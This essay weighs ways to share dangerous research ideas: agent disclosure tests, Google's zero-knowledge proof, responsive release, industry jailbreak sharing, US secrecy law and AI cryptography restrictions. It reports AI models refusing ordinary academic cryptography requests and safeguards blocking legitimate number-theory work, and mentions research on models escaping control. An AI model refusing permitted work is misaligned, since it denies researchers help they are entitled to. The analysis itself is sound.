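According to the economic model, an agent should reveal nothing when unprotected and everything when protected. The agents' average disclosure score rose only from 0.303 to 0.468, so they revealed too much without protection and too little with it. Most of the rise came from the claim of security alone, which a dishonest buyer could make just as easily, and a passing check added only 0.023.

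The models varied widely around that small average. After a passing check, seven models revealed more than they had on the claim alone, and three revealed less. GPT-4o's average fell from 0.750 to 0.219, and more than half of its replies revealed practically nothing. All ten models revealed less after a failed check, though GPT-5.2 still revealed over 40% of the details.

Bottazzi and Park did not use a real sealed environment, and the tool returned a scripted answer. They say a real one would have hidden the replies they needed to score. The instructions also told the models that real sealed environments are imperfect and asked them to weigh the deal against the risk of leaks, so some reluctance was reasonable. Each run tested one reply, not a whole negotiation, and newer models may behave differently.

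The results are a good reason not to let the agent decide whether its surroundings are safe. The inventor can instead check the hardware's report before loading the idea, then order the agent to reveal everything. This arrangement would avoid much of the problem the test found, though the test did not cover it. The language model would also have to run inside the sealed environment, because an agent that consults an ordinary chatbot gives the idea to the chatbot's operator.

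### Zero-knowledge proofs and Google's secret circuits

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without showing them why. Cryptographers invented the technique in the 1980s. In March 2026 a team led by Google used the technique to show that it had an important research result it was refusing to publish.

The result concerned elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. A large enough quantum computer could break it, and Google's researchers had found a way to do so with a much smaller machine than previously estimated. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) wanted to warn people to replace this cryptography without giving attackers the quantum circuits, which are the step-by-step instructions for the attack. But they worried that an alarming estimate without evidence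 would look unscientific and could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

The team wrote a program that takes a circuit as secret input, runs it on about 9,000 random test cases, and counts the memory and operations the circuit needs. The circuit performs one step, called point addition, that accounts for most of the resources the attack needs. The team then used software to produce a proof that the program ran correctly and gave the stated result. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

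The team also published the circuit's SHA-256 hash, which committed them to one circuit. They generated the test cases from the circuit so that nobody could pick easy ones. A circuit that gave wrong answers on even 1% of inputs would have almost no chance of passing every test. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the proof reveals two details of their method, but both were standard in recent work.

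In April the security company Trail of Bits announced that it had exploited a flaw in the proof to forge a better one (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google's program did not check that its secret input was well formed, so Trail of Bits could include operations that the program carried out but did not count. The forged proof passed Google's original verification and was for a circuit that supposedly needed no Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs still require trust, but in software and the people who write it rather than in scientific experts.

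The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, released *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which shows how to build circuits with similar costs. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explains how this happened. Gidney, one of the Google researchers, writes that four months before announcing the proof, the team had published a key technique in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and worked out the rest. (Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, puts the secret's life at only a few days, but Gidney's account gives the dates.)

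*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved a point-addition circuit and could build on one another's work. Entries were scored by multiplying memory by the number of Toffoli gates, where lower is better. By 26 July, the best score was about half of Google's. The contest's rules made the task somewhat easier, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a version of the circuit adapted for the full attack still needed less memory and fewer gates than Google had reported.

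When Google announced the result, Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other teams to follow its example. Gidney now thinks that would be a mistake and favours open publication, because announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. The contest, for example, was a direct result of Google's paper. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, and criminals and governments learn from the announcement whom to threaten.

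Stephenson and colleagues had raised the second problem a year earlier, using the wartime atomic bomb project as an example. Merely confirming a controlled chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. They also warn that a buyer may not know which facts to ask for, and could get proof that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel without learning that the machine is an elephant.

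Anthropic and OpenAI revealed much less about the weaknesses they found in 2026. Their statement names no algorithm and contains no hash or zero-knowledge proof. This gives rivals less information, but outsiders can't check the claim from the statement and have to trust the companies or the US government.

Google's approach worked as well as it did because a computer could test the claim exactly. Some theoretical AI ideas can also be tested this way. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh) describes how someone could show that they have a proof of a theorem, written for the proof-checking program Lean, without revealing the proof. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a student project at MIT, presents two ways of doing this that work but are limited by current tools.

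Proving claims about a training method is much harder, because proving each operation takes far more computing than carrying it out, and training involves far more operations. Google's program simulated roughly 150 billion operations (17 million for each of 9,024 tests). A single chip training a model at 100 trillion operations a second would do more than 50 million times as many in a day. A proof about the finished model's answers would take less computing, but wouldn't show how the researcher had trained it.

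### Showing the training method to one reviewer

The lone researcher has no public to warn, so announcing the method with a proof would do little except attract attention. The researcher would do better to vet one reviewer as far as possible, then approach them privately.

Before the first conversation, the researcher should write the method down and publish its hash, without saying what the hash is for. The reviewer can do the same with their own unpublished notes on training methods. If they later disagree about who had an idea first, both will have evidence.

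The researcher can demonstrate the method without explaining it. The reviewer brings training data and test questions that the researcher has never seen, chooses the size of a small model, and watches it train on the researcher's workstation, which is disconnected from the internet. For comparison, the reviewer also runs an ordinary training procedure on the same data. The reviewer sees the scores and the training time but not the code. Using new questions rules out a leak into the training data, and disconnecting the machine prevents the researcher from secretly passing the questions to a larger model.

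The reviewer would still learn that a large improvement is possible on ordinary equipment, which might prompt them to look for it. A nondisclosure agreement could cover that fact, and a reviewer may be more willing to sign one that covers a single test result than one covering a method they haven't seen. If the gain disappears on the reviewer's data, the researcher will learn this without revealing the method. If the gain holds up, the next test will need a larger cluster, and whoever runs it will probably have to see the code.

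## Sharing restricted ideas between organisations

Suppose the alignment organisation that received the faster training method confirms the speedup on its own machines. Another organisation may be working on the same problem, or may already know why the method fails in very large models. Neither can ask the other without revealing some of what it knows, and they may not know they have anything to discuss.

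### A private hub for alignment research

In 2022 an independent alignment researcher proposed a central hub for alignment work that isn't obviously safe to publish, usually because it touches on capabilities. Anyone would be able to submit work, whether or not they belonged to an organisation. Approved readers would browse the entries they had permission to see and discuss them in a private forum. Researchers already shared private documents with friends, but the proposer thought that practice would be hard to extend safely to strangers.

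Besides a case much like that of the faster training method, the proposal described two more ordinary ones. In one, an independent researcher wants to start an alignment project that draws on capability results from an obscure part of the published literature. Drawing attention to those results might do more harm than the project does good. The researcher finds no similar alignment work, but can't tell whether nobody has tried it, others have kept quiet about it, or the search missed it. Asking publicly might answer this, but would also draw attention to the results.

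In the other case, an employee of a large technology company notices that an internal finding matters for alignment. The company won't pursue or publish it because it doesn't advance capabilities. But some colleagues object to releasing it because it might hint at future products, and the employee gives up.

The hub would help the independent researcher much more than the employee. The researcher is free to share the idea and mainly needs a reader who knows what others have tried. The employee needs the company's consent, and a company that fears revealing its product plans has little reason to trust a hub that its competitors' staff also use.

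Because members compete, reading rights also can't follow a single ranking in which each reader can see everything open to those ranked below. Suppose Company A will share a finding with independent researchers but not with Company B, and B will share one of its own with the researchers but not with A. Whichever company's staff rank higher can read the other's finding, and if they rank equally, each can read the other's. The hub therefore has to keep a separate list of permitted readers for each entry. Ten organisations can form 1,023 different groups of readers, while a ranking would have only ten levels.

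Two people who aren't allowed to read each other's entries can't discover that their work belongs together. Someone who can read both has to notice the connection and advise each of them without passing on what the other wrote. The proposer expected this to be manageable while the field was small, but it gets harder if the coordinators also face restrictions on what they can read. If the hub holds 90 entries and three coordinators each read a different 30, they can compare only 1,305 of the 4,005 possible pairs, about a third. Giving one coordinator access to every entry would make all the comparisons possible, but that person could then leak every entry.

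The proposer wanted sound but ordinary security, because the hub was not meant to collect the most dangerous secrets in one place. Kidnapping a reader seemed a less likely threat than a company hiring somebody senior from a rival. The proposer also conceded that a place to submit capability-related alignment work might encourage more of it, but argued that it would most encourage people who had avoided such work for fear of publishing it. That is plausible for the first users, though a successful hub would eventually attract less cautious people.

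### How people in the field responded

The proposer asked about a dozen people in the field. They generally thought the hub might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had. Nobody was keen to do the coordinating work. The proposer also came to expect people in large organisations to submit only what they would have published anyway. Paying trusted, well-informed people to coordinate would take them away from research. The proposer concluded that there was a real gap in coordination but that this hub would fill it badly.

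Twelve people is a small sample. If one in ten suitable people were willing to coordinate, there would still be a 28% chance that none of the 12 polled would volunteer. But a coordinator needs technical knowledge and the trust of several organisations, so there are few suitable people to ask.

The lukewarm replies may also reflect the hub's small size at the start. If any two members have a 3% chance of holding work that matters to each other, a member's chance of finding at least one match is 24% in a hub of ten and 78% in a hub of 50. Each person could then be right that joining an empty hub wouldn't help them, even if they would all gain from joining together.

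### One shared space without separate permissions

Another alignment researcher made roughly that argument in reply, saying that the hub was meant to solve a problem of the whole field and should not be judged by whether it solved the problems of particular people. This researcher proposed a simpler system, in which one alignment organisation, or several together, would run a single private space like the shared documents and chat channels of one laboratory. Outsiders who signed a confidentiality agreement and accepted limits on publishing and working for competitors could read everything. They would receive no salary and report to nobody. Without separate permissions, the space would not need coordinators to connect people who couldn't see each other's work.

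The researcher could not imagine such a space going unused. Three people had been frustrated enough to write about the problem, readers had agreed with them, and another safety researcher had privately described the same frustration. This evidence shows that some people wanted a solution, but not that they would accept the terms of this one. People had also praised the original hub and then declined to run it.

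The reply itself gives reasons to expect few members. Academics and doctoral students want to publish, which leaves mostly independent researchers, some of whom are independent because they are less involved in the field or less able. Having several organisations run the space would answer this objection, as the researcher thought, because their staff would be members too. But it would also bring back the problem of rivals who don't want to read each other's work or share their own.

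Full access also means that any member could leak everything. If 40 members are each 99% reliable, there is a 33% chance that at least one leaks. The researcher had only mildly hazardous discussions in mind, and for those the risk may be worth taking. Such a shared space would suit the independent researcher with the obscure literature, but not the holder of the faster training method, for whom a one-in-three chance of a leak is too high.

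### Responsive release

Responsive release lets a team delay publication without giving up its claim to a finding, and doesn't require it to show the finding to another organisation at all. Wasil and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for AI labs, mainly for algorithmic insights and general knowledge about progress, such as scaling laws. It works as follows:

1. The team writes a paper about the finding, timestamps it and puts it in an encrypted private store.
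2. It adds a short security statement explaining why it decided not to publish.
3. The paper stays in the store until a different team publishes the same finding or one that is sufficiently similar. This is the trigger, and the original team then publishes its paper along with the security statement.
4. If nobody publishes a similar finding within a set time, the original team may choose to publish first.
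5. At any point the team can appeal for an exemption by arguing that publication would do more good than harm, for instance by helping safety research. The lab's review board could decide.

Wasil and colleagues compare the store to the registries where social scientists record plans for their experiments. They also hope the security statements will start a public discussion about whether the second team should have published.

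They acknowledge that the original team won't get full credit. If two papers appear one after the other, they will probably share the citations and press coverage. A timestamp proves who had the finding first, but other researchers tend to cite the paper they learned it from. The arrangement therefore appeals most to people who want protection against accusations of copying, and least to junior researchers who need a well-known paper to get a job.

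Somebody also has to decide what counts as the same finding, and mistakes can be dangerous. Suppose 500 papers on training methods appear in a year, and a reviewer wrongly judges one in 1,000 unrelated papers to be a match. There is a 39% chance of at least one false match, which would release a secret that nobody else had published. Missing a true match does less harm because the team can correct it later. The reviewer should therefore require strong evidence of a match, and the team should list in the security statement the details another paper would have to contain.

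Even a true match may cover only part of the stored paper. If the other team has published the basic method without showing how to make it work in large models, publishing the whole stored paper would reveal more than the public already knows. The original team should release only the part that matches.

Wasil and colleagues also accept that the scheme could delay safety work, which is why they include the appeal. But alignment researchers outside the lab can't ask for a method they have never heard of, so the only people able to appeal are those who chose to store it.

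A different problem appears if the scheme succeeds. A release happens only when some team publishes, so if ten teams discover a method and all put it in their private stores, nothing triggers a release. Each team may believe that only it has the method, and all ten will keep guarding something that every competitor already has. A trusted body comparing the stores would notice this, but it would need the same well-informed coordinators that the private hub failed to find. It would also be an attractive target, because it would hold findings that their discoverers thought too risky to publish. Wasil and colleagues expect only marginal risks of leaks or spying, which seems optimistic.

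The time limit partly solves this problem, but the authors don't have to publish when it expires, so a finding could stay secret indefinitely. It would be better to require a new decision at that point, with someone other than the authors taking part.

### The training method on a calendar

The organisation might use a one-year limit for the faster training method. Its coordinator and the outsider named on the access list would act as the review board. The dates and events below are invented.

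| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The researcher finishes a paper on the method | They store it with a security statement and publish its hash |
| 12 April 2027 | Experiments confirm the gain in larger models | They store and timestamp a second paper with those results |
| 7 June 2027 | A member of the project appeals on behalf of a second alignment organisation | The board lets two vetted people there see the method, but refuses publication |
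| 20 September 2027 | A university team reports faster training of image models | The board finds that the paper lacks the essential step, and releases nothing |
| 15 November 2027 | A company publishes the same change for language models | The board confirms the match within two weeks, and the researcher publishes the January paper |
| 11 January 2028 | The time limit would have expired | If nobody had published, the board would have decided again |

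The researcher can prove that they had the method ten months before the company published it, but will probably share the credit. Apart from the two people admitted in June, outside alignment researchers have gone without a confirmed method for seven months. If the company didn't already have the method in April, the delay also spared the public seven months of any harm the method might do. The researcher may never find out whether the delay achieved anything.

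The April paper stays in the store if the company's paper does not cover larger models. The June decision is the most useful entry in the table because it gets the method to people who can test it for safety, without waiting for a competitor to publish. But it depends on the organisation already knowing whom to approach.

### What AI companies share with each other

Wasil and colleagues suggested in 2023 that labs also needed a forum for exchanging safety-critical information too sensitive to publish. A limited version now exists through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement that the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as narrow in scope and restricted to members.

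The agreement lets members share three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities in AI models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The second is threats, such as the methods people use to try to steal or manipulate a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping to make biological weapons or letting a model act on its own.

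The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research. A member can therefore use a shared jailbreak in safety research, but the agreement doesn't cover an idea merely because it belongs to safety research.

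Judging from the published definitions, some early-stage ideas would qualify and others would not.

| Early-stage idea | Would the agreement cover it? |
|---|---|
| A new way round a model's safeguards | Yes, as a vulnerability |
| Evidence that attackers can defeat a safety technique | Probably, as a weakness |
| Early signs that a model can help design a pathogen | Yes, as a capability of concern |
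| A training method that might make models more honest | Not obviously |
| A faster way to train any model | Not obviously |

The faster training method concerns how to build a model, so the agreement would not cover it even if its discoverer worked for a member. The agreement covers what a model can do and how somebody might attack or misuse it. It leaves out most of what a competitor would want to copy, which probably made it easier for the companies to sign.

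The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement. The Forum has also used shared material to write guidance on biology and computer security requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. It credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures and has not published the full agreement, so outsiders can't judge the size of those improvements.

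Companies come closest to sharing early research with each other shortly before publishing it. The Forum has arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about work such as Anthropic's paper on several jailbreaking vulnerabilities, so that those firms could prepare before attackers read about it. This is valuable, but the author has already decided to publish. That fits the prediction that most of what large organisations shared through a private channel would be work they were willing to make public. A jailbreak collection is an exception, since a company might never publish one.

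The Forum plans to admit other leading AI companies and to explore sharing with governments. It warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to legal penalties or triggers a duty to report to a regulator. An independent researcher has no obvious way to share an idea except by persuading a member to submit it.

Newer schemes also deal mostly with security or standards. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chip-maker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would circulate intelligence about threats involving AI agents (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). The alliance had more than 120 members (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026), which helps it spread warnings but would make it very hard to keep a research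 idea secret.

In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compares it to FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. A Chinese-language account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), lists its planned tasks as supporting outside tests of models, setting rules for reporting incidents, putting companies' voluntary promises into practice and accrediting auditors, but does not list exchanging research ideas.

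### Competition law

Rival companies that exchange research must comply with competition law (antitrust law in the United States), which restricts agreements that reduce competition. The Forum built its sharing system with this in mind. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, its director still asked for clearer official guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets companies share (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

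The question drew much more attention that September, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced systems. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Within a week, a lawsuit, reported in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), accused the companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

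Telling a rival about a danger is different from agreeing with that rival to hold a product back. According to Claims Journal, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies only when they share information about AI systems escaping human control, biological or computer-security threats, or Chinese firms' efforts to take their data. The bill might cover research on why a model escapes its developers' control, but probably not a faster training method. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an effort to attach an antitrust exemption to annual defence legislation.

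AI companies have also sought a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson likewise doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption.

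Many competition lawyers think that existing law leaves companies enough room to work together on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether rivals that coordinate to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One said that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing a Supreme Court ruling on an engineers' association, doubted that the law allows safety benefits to offset reduced competition at all.

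These experts were discussing slowdowns, not private research exchanges, but their answers suggest where the legal risk lies. A lab that decides alone to store a method under responsive release has made no agreement with anyone. If ten competing labs agree not to publish or use a cheaper way to train models, a court could see a pact to suppress an innovation, even if the labs cite security reasons. The unilateralist's curse gives labs a reason to decide together, but doing so carries more risk under competition law than deciding alone.

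The alignment organisation and the second organisation that sees the training method in June are in an easier position if neither sells AI systems. They could still use the Forum's approach by naming the two readers and listing what those readers may do with the method. The agreement should also state that each side may use and publish anything it discovers independently. This would keep the agreement from looking like a pact to suppress the method, and make people who already have similar ideas more willing to sign.

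## National rules on who may see AI research

Even organisations that don't compete need to know whether the law lets them share a discovery with each other. In the United States, three sets of rules can apply to private, privately funded research: the Atomic Energy Act, patent secrecy law, and export controls. These rules were written with weapons and military technology in mind, and they fit untested AI ideas poorly.

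### What US law already controls

Ordinary classification doesn't cover private research. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced or commissioned it, so they can't classify a method that someone invents on their own workstation, however dangerous it is.

Nuclear information is the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even if no official has reviewed it. So is data about producing nuclear fuel and using it to generate energy, unless officials have released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government holds that the rule applies even to a private citizen who works something out alone. If AI research had the same status, the lone researcher with the faster training method would have had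 to keep it secret before knowing whether it worked.

The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers only patent applications, so it would miss most AI ideas. Defence agencies review applications in sensitive fields, and if they conclude that publication would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The inventor can't get a patent while the order stands, but can claim compensation. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely, and more than 5,000 have been in force at a time in recent years. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received one for a cipher device at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). The government withdrew the order within months, after protests.

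US export controls restrict sending certain technology abroad. They also treat explaining it to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has similar protected status. Fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, is exempt as long as the researchers are free to publish the results and intend to. This is why American universities can let foreign students work on most projects without a licence.

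The exemption suits open science but makes it harder to share risky work cautiously. Someone who withholds a method because it may be dangerous no longer intends to publish it, so they can't rely on the exemption. They may then need a licence to show one vetted foreign colleague something they could legally have posted online for everyone. This matters only if the method is on a control list or the colleague's country or employer is under restrictions. The lists have mostly named chips, machines and weapons technology, not ways of training a model.

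For the lone researcher, if they work in the United States, the position is roughly this:

| What the researcher does with the method | Rule that could apply |
|---|---|
| Explains it to an American engineer | None of the three |
| Explains it to a foreign engineer, in the United States or abroad | Export controls, if they cover the method or the recipient |
| Applies for a patent | A secrecy order, and a licence requirement for filing abroad soon afterwards |
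| Publishes it | Usually none, because export controls exempt most published information |

### Could the government classify private AI research?

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that if Congress extended the nuclear approach to AI, enforcing secrecy on privately produced research would be a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. Courts presume that such bans violate the First Amendment.

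Their argument begins with whether AI research is speech. The First Amendment protects academic research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. It probably also protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. In the 1990s, courts in California sided with Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption method without a government licence, though the rulings don't bind other courts. Model weights are different because they are machine instructions that nobody reads. The law therefore makes weights the easiest to regulate and ideas the hardest, even though companies can already lock up their weights but not their ideas.

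The government has to enforce a secrecy label to stop anyone from publishing. Prosecutors can charge people after a leak, but a trial may expose more secrets, so officials often deal with leaks quietly. To stop publication in advance, the government has to persuade a judge that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to do so in 1971, when *The New York Times* published the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

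The US government succeeded once in blocking publication, in 1979, when a district court barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order lasted about six months, until a newspaper published a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on it, so Mark and Scher regard the born-secret rule as nearly untested. The case also shows that a court order achieves little once several people know the secret.

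The government could point to the destructive power of a hydrogen bomb, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher could find no comparable demonstration for AI. They doubted that speculative risks, even risks to human survival, would be enough to justify an order blocking publication. An early-stage idea is an even weaker basis for such an order, because a judge can hardly find that publishing a method would do immediate damage if nobody knows whether it works.

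Courts might uphold some narrower measures. They could allow an order against a single publication if the government had hard evidence of a specific harm. They would apply a more lenient test to a licensing system for model releases if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify each refusal. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful negotiation, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think regulators could make a similar argument about models that help people build biological weapons. They also expect that an agency would need new powers from Congress for either licensing or classification, and that normal rule-making may be too slow for AI.

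The government can also ask researchers to agree to secrecy. People who accept a security clearance promise to submit their writing for review, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such a promise against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who published a book without permission. A clearance requirement therefore avoids much of the constitutional problem, at least for people who are free to refuse the clearance.

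Scientists have sometimes kept results secret when no law required it. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold nuclear results that might help Germany. Probably the most important was a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Withholding the graphite result mattered only because they had made that mistake.

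### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

The first big test of government control over AI findings concerned mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in private talks under way since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

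On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses in current cryptography. The companies had found the weaknesses separately, had restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

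By then the press was reporting that the NSA wanted to restrict cryptographic research, according to a timeline in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by an academic cryptographer. On 4 December the *Financial Times* reported that the agency had asked the companies to pause their cryptographic research and limit further work to small teams cooperating with it. Two days later Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive research, limits on what commercial users could do, and privileged access for itself to discoveries. Reuters relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

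Accounts conflict about what followed. Constantin (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that all three companies had paused work, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the reports. According to Grubbs, the agency described its collaboration as a way to protect the companies' research and staff from foreign spies.

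The NSA's legal authority to impose restrictions is also unclear, as Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) points out. The agency needs no such authority to make a request, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply. The discoveries are much stronger evidence of danger than anything Mark and Scher could cite in 2025, but both the companies and the government have said publicly that there is no immediate threat. If the companies refused and officials sought a court order, a judge applying the Pentagon Papers test would want to know why publication would change that. Officials might argue that the published methods would let attackers exploit the weaknesses before anyone could replace the old cryptography, but the government would have to prove it.

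Companies can impose restrictions that a government might not be able to. On 8 December Anthropic barred its customers, including the security professionals in its verification programme, from using its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Anthropic expects its new safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but admits that they may block legitimate work in number theory and complexity theory. Cryptographers could be affected far more often, because if one session in 10,000 involves cryptographic research, 0.006% of all sessions could be 60% of cryptographic research sessions. The First Amendment doesn't stop a company from refusing its customers, although a court might take a different view if officials had coerced the company.

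The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wants careful disclosure of dangerous discoveries but opposes slowing the research that produces them. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so a pause in research leaves people relying on less-tested ciphers. No one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies, either. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without a financial interest would make the same case.

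Anthropic had already applied this distinction in late November. It published attacks on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum methods, because the attacks would require an extremely powerful quantum computer. A few days later it withheld the findings that affect systems in use. Castro (2026) adds in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that restricting the search for weaknesses could leave businesses and the government more exposed to attack.

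Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, start-ups and universities to lose access to the best tools, and some cryptographers to leave the country. Grubbs made these predictions within days of the first reports, but colleagues had already told Grubbs that AI models were refusing ordinary academic requests. The NSA's interests deserve as much scrutiny as any other reader's, because an agency that also breaks codes may be tempted to use a weakness before helping people to fix it.

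Only part of Goldwasser's argument applies to the faster training method. Other people could discover the method too, but an early warning about it is less useful than one about a weak cipher. Cryptographers who find a weakness can tell people to switch ciphers, but nobody can replace the world's chips with ones on which the method doesn't work.

### Four regimes for a US–China agreement

AI 2040, a scenario with accompanying policy proposals published in 2026, includes a transparency plan that starts from a different question. The plan assumes that the United States and China have agreed to keep AI development safe, and asks who should then see the research. Each government must be able to check the other without trusting it, no state should be able to steal model weights, and the public should still be able to use the best models. The authors consider four regimes:

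| Regime | Who sees new methods | Estimated share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, almost immediately | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside guarded data centres; outsiders get reports that both governments have approved | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and cannot send information out | 14% |
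| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, because there are no new methods to see | No estimate |

Under total research transparency, which the authors prefer, companies would still own their data centres, but anyone could read the code, follow the experiments and buy computing time to run their own. Model weights and much of the training data would stay hidden. To prevent them from leaking, the plan would cap information leaving the data centres at about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public database.

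The cap greatly slows the transfer of model weights but barely delays the transfer of ideas. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days to send if nothing else were using the connection, and the transfer would leave a trace in the public record. A five-kilobyte description of a training method would take five thousandths of a second. Algorithmic security therefore has to confine people as well as files, since a researcher can also memorize the method and go home with it.

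The leak estimates are little more than guesses. The authors call them very rough, acknowledge that they are not security experts, and don't specify a period. If 47% of algorithms leaked over five years at a steady rate, about 12% would leak in the first year. If the same share leaked over six months, the first-year figure would be 72%. A covert project would lag far behind at the lower rate but nearly keep up at the higher one. The estimates also count every algorithm equally, although a few probably matter far more than the rest.

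The estimate for even total transparency is only 67%, because some progress comes from better training data, which would stay hidden. If the estimates are roughly right, filtered transparency would protect only another 20% of algorithms, and outsiders would lose most of their ability to check the research. According to the paper, keeping algorithms from a determined state would be extremely hard under any regime. The main protection it proposes is to limit how many new algorithms anyone develops.

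### The argument for openness

The first argument for publishing safety evidence is that outsiders could check a company's claims. Under an agreement, governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which training methods to allow. The experts with the latest evidence now mostly work for the companies that the rules would bind, so their advice is not impartial. Showing the evidence to rival companies would help, because rivals like to point out each other's recklessness, but they also share an interest in weak rules for the whole industry. Independent experts would be better, if officials chose the right ones. Publishing the evidence avoids that choice and lets anyone find a mistake. It would also let many more alignment researchers work with the newest models.

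This is convincing for large, finished safety claims, where one overlooked assumption could be disastrous. But a company may run thousands of experiments a day, and access to the evidence doesn't mean anyone will read it carefully. The paper also admits that if companies couldn't keep results private, they might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as testing their own models for bad behaviour.

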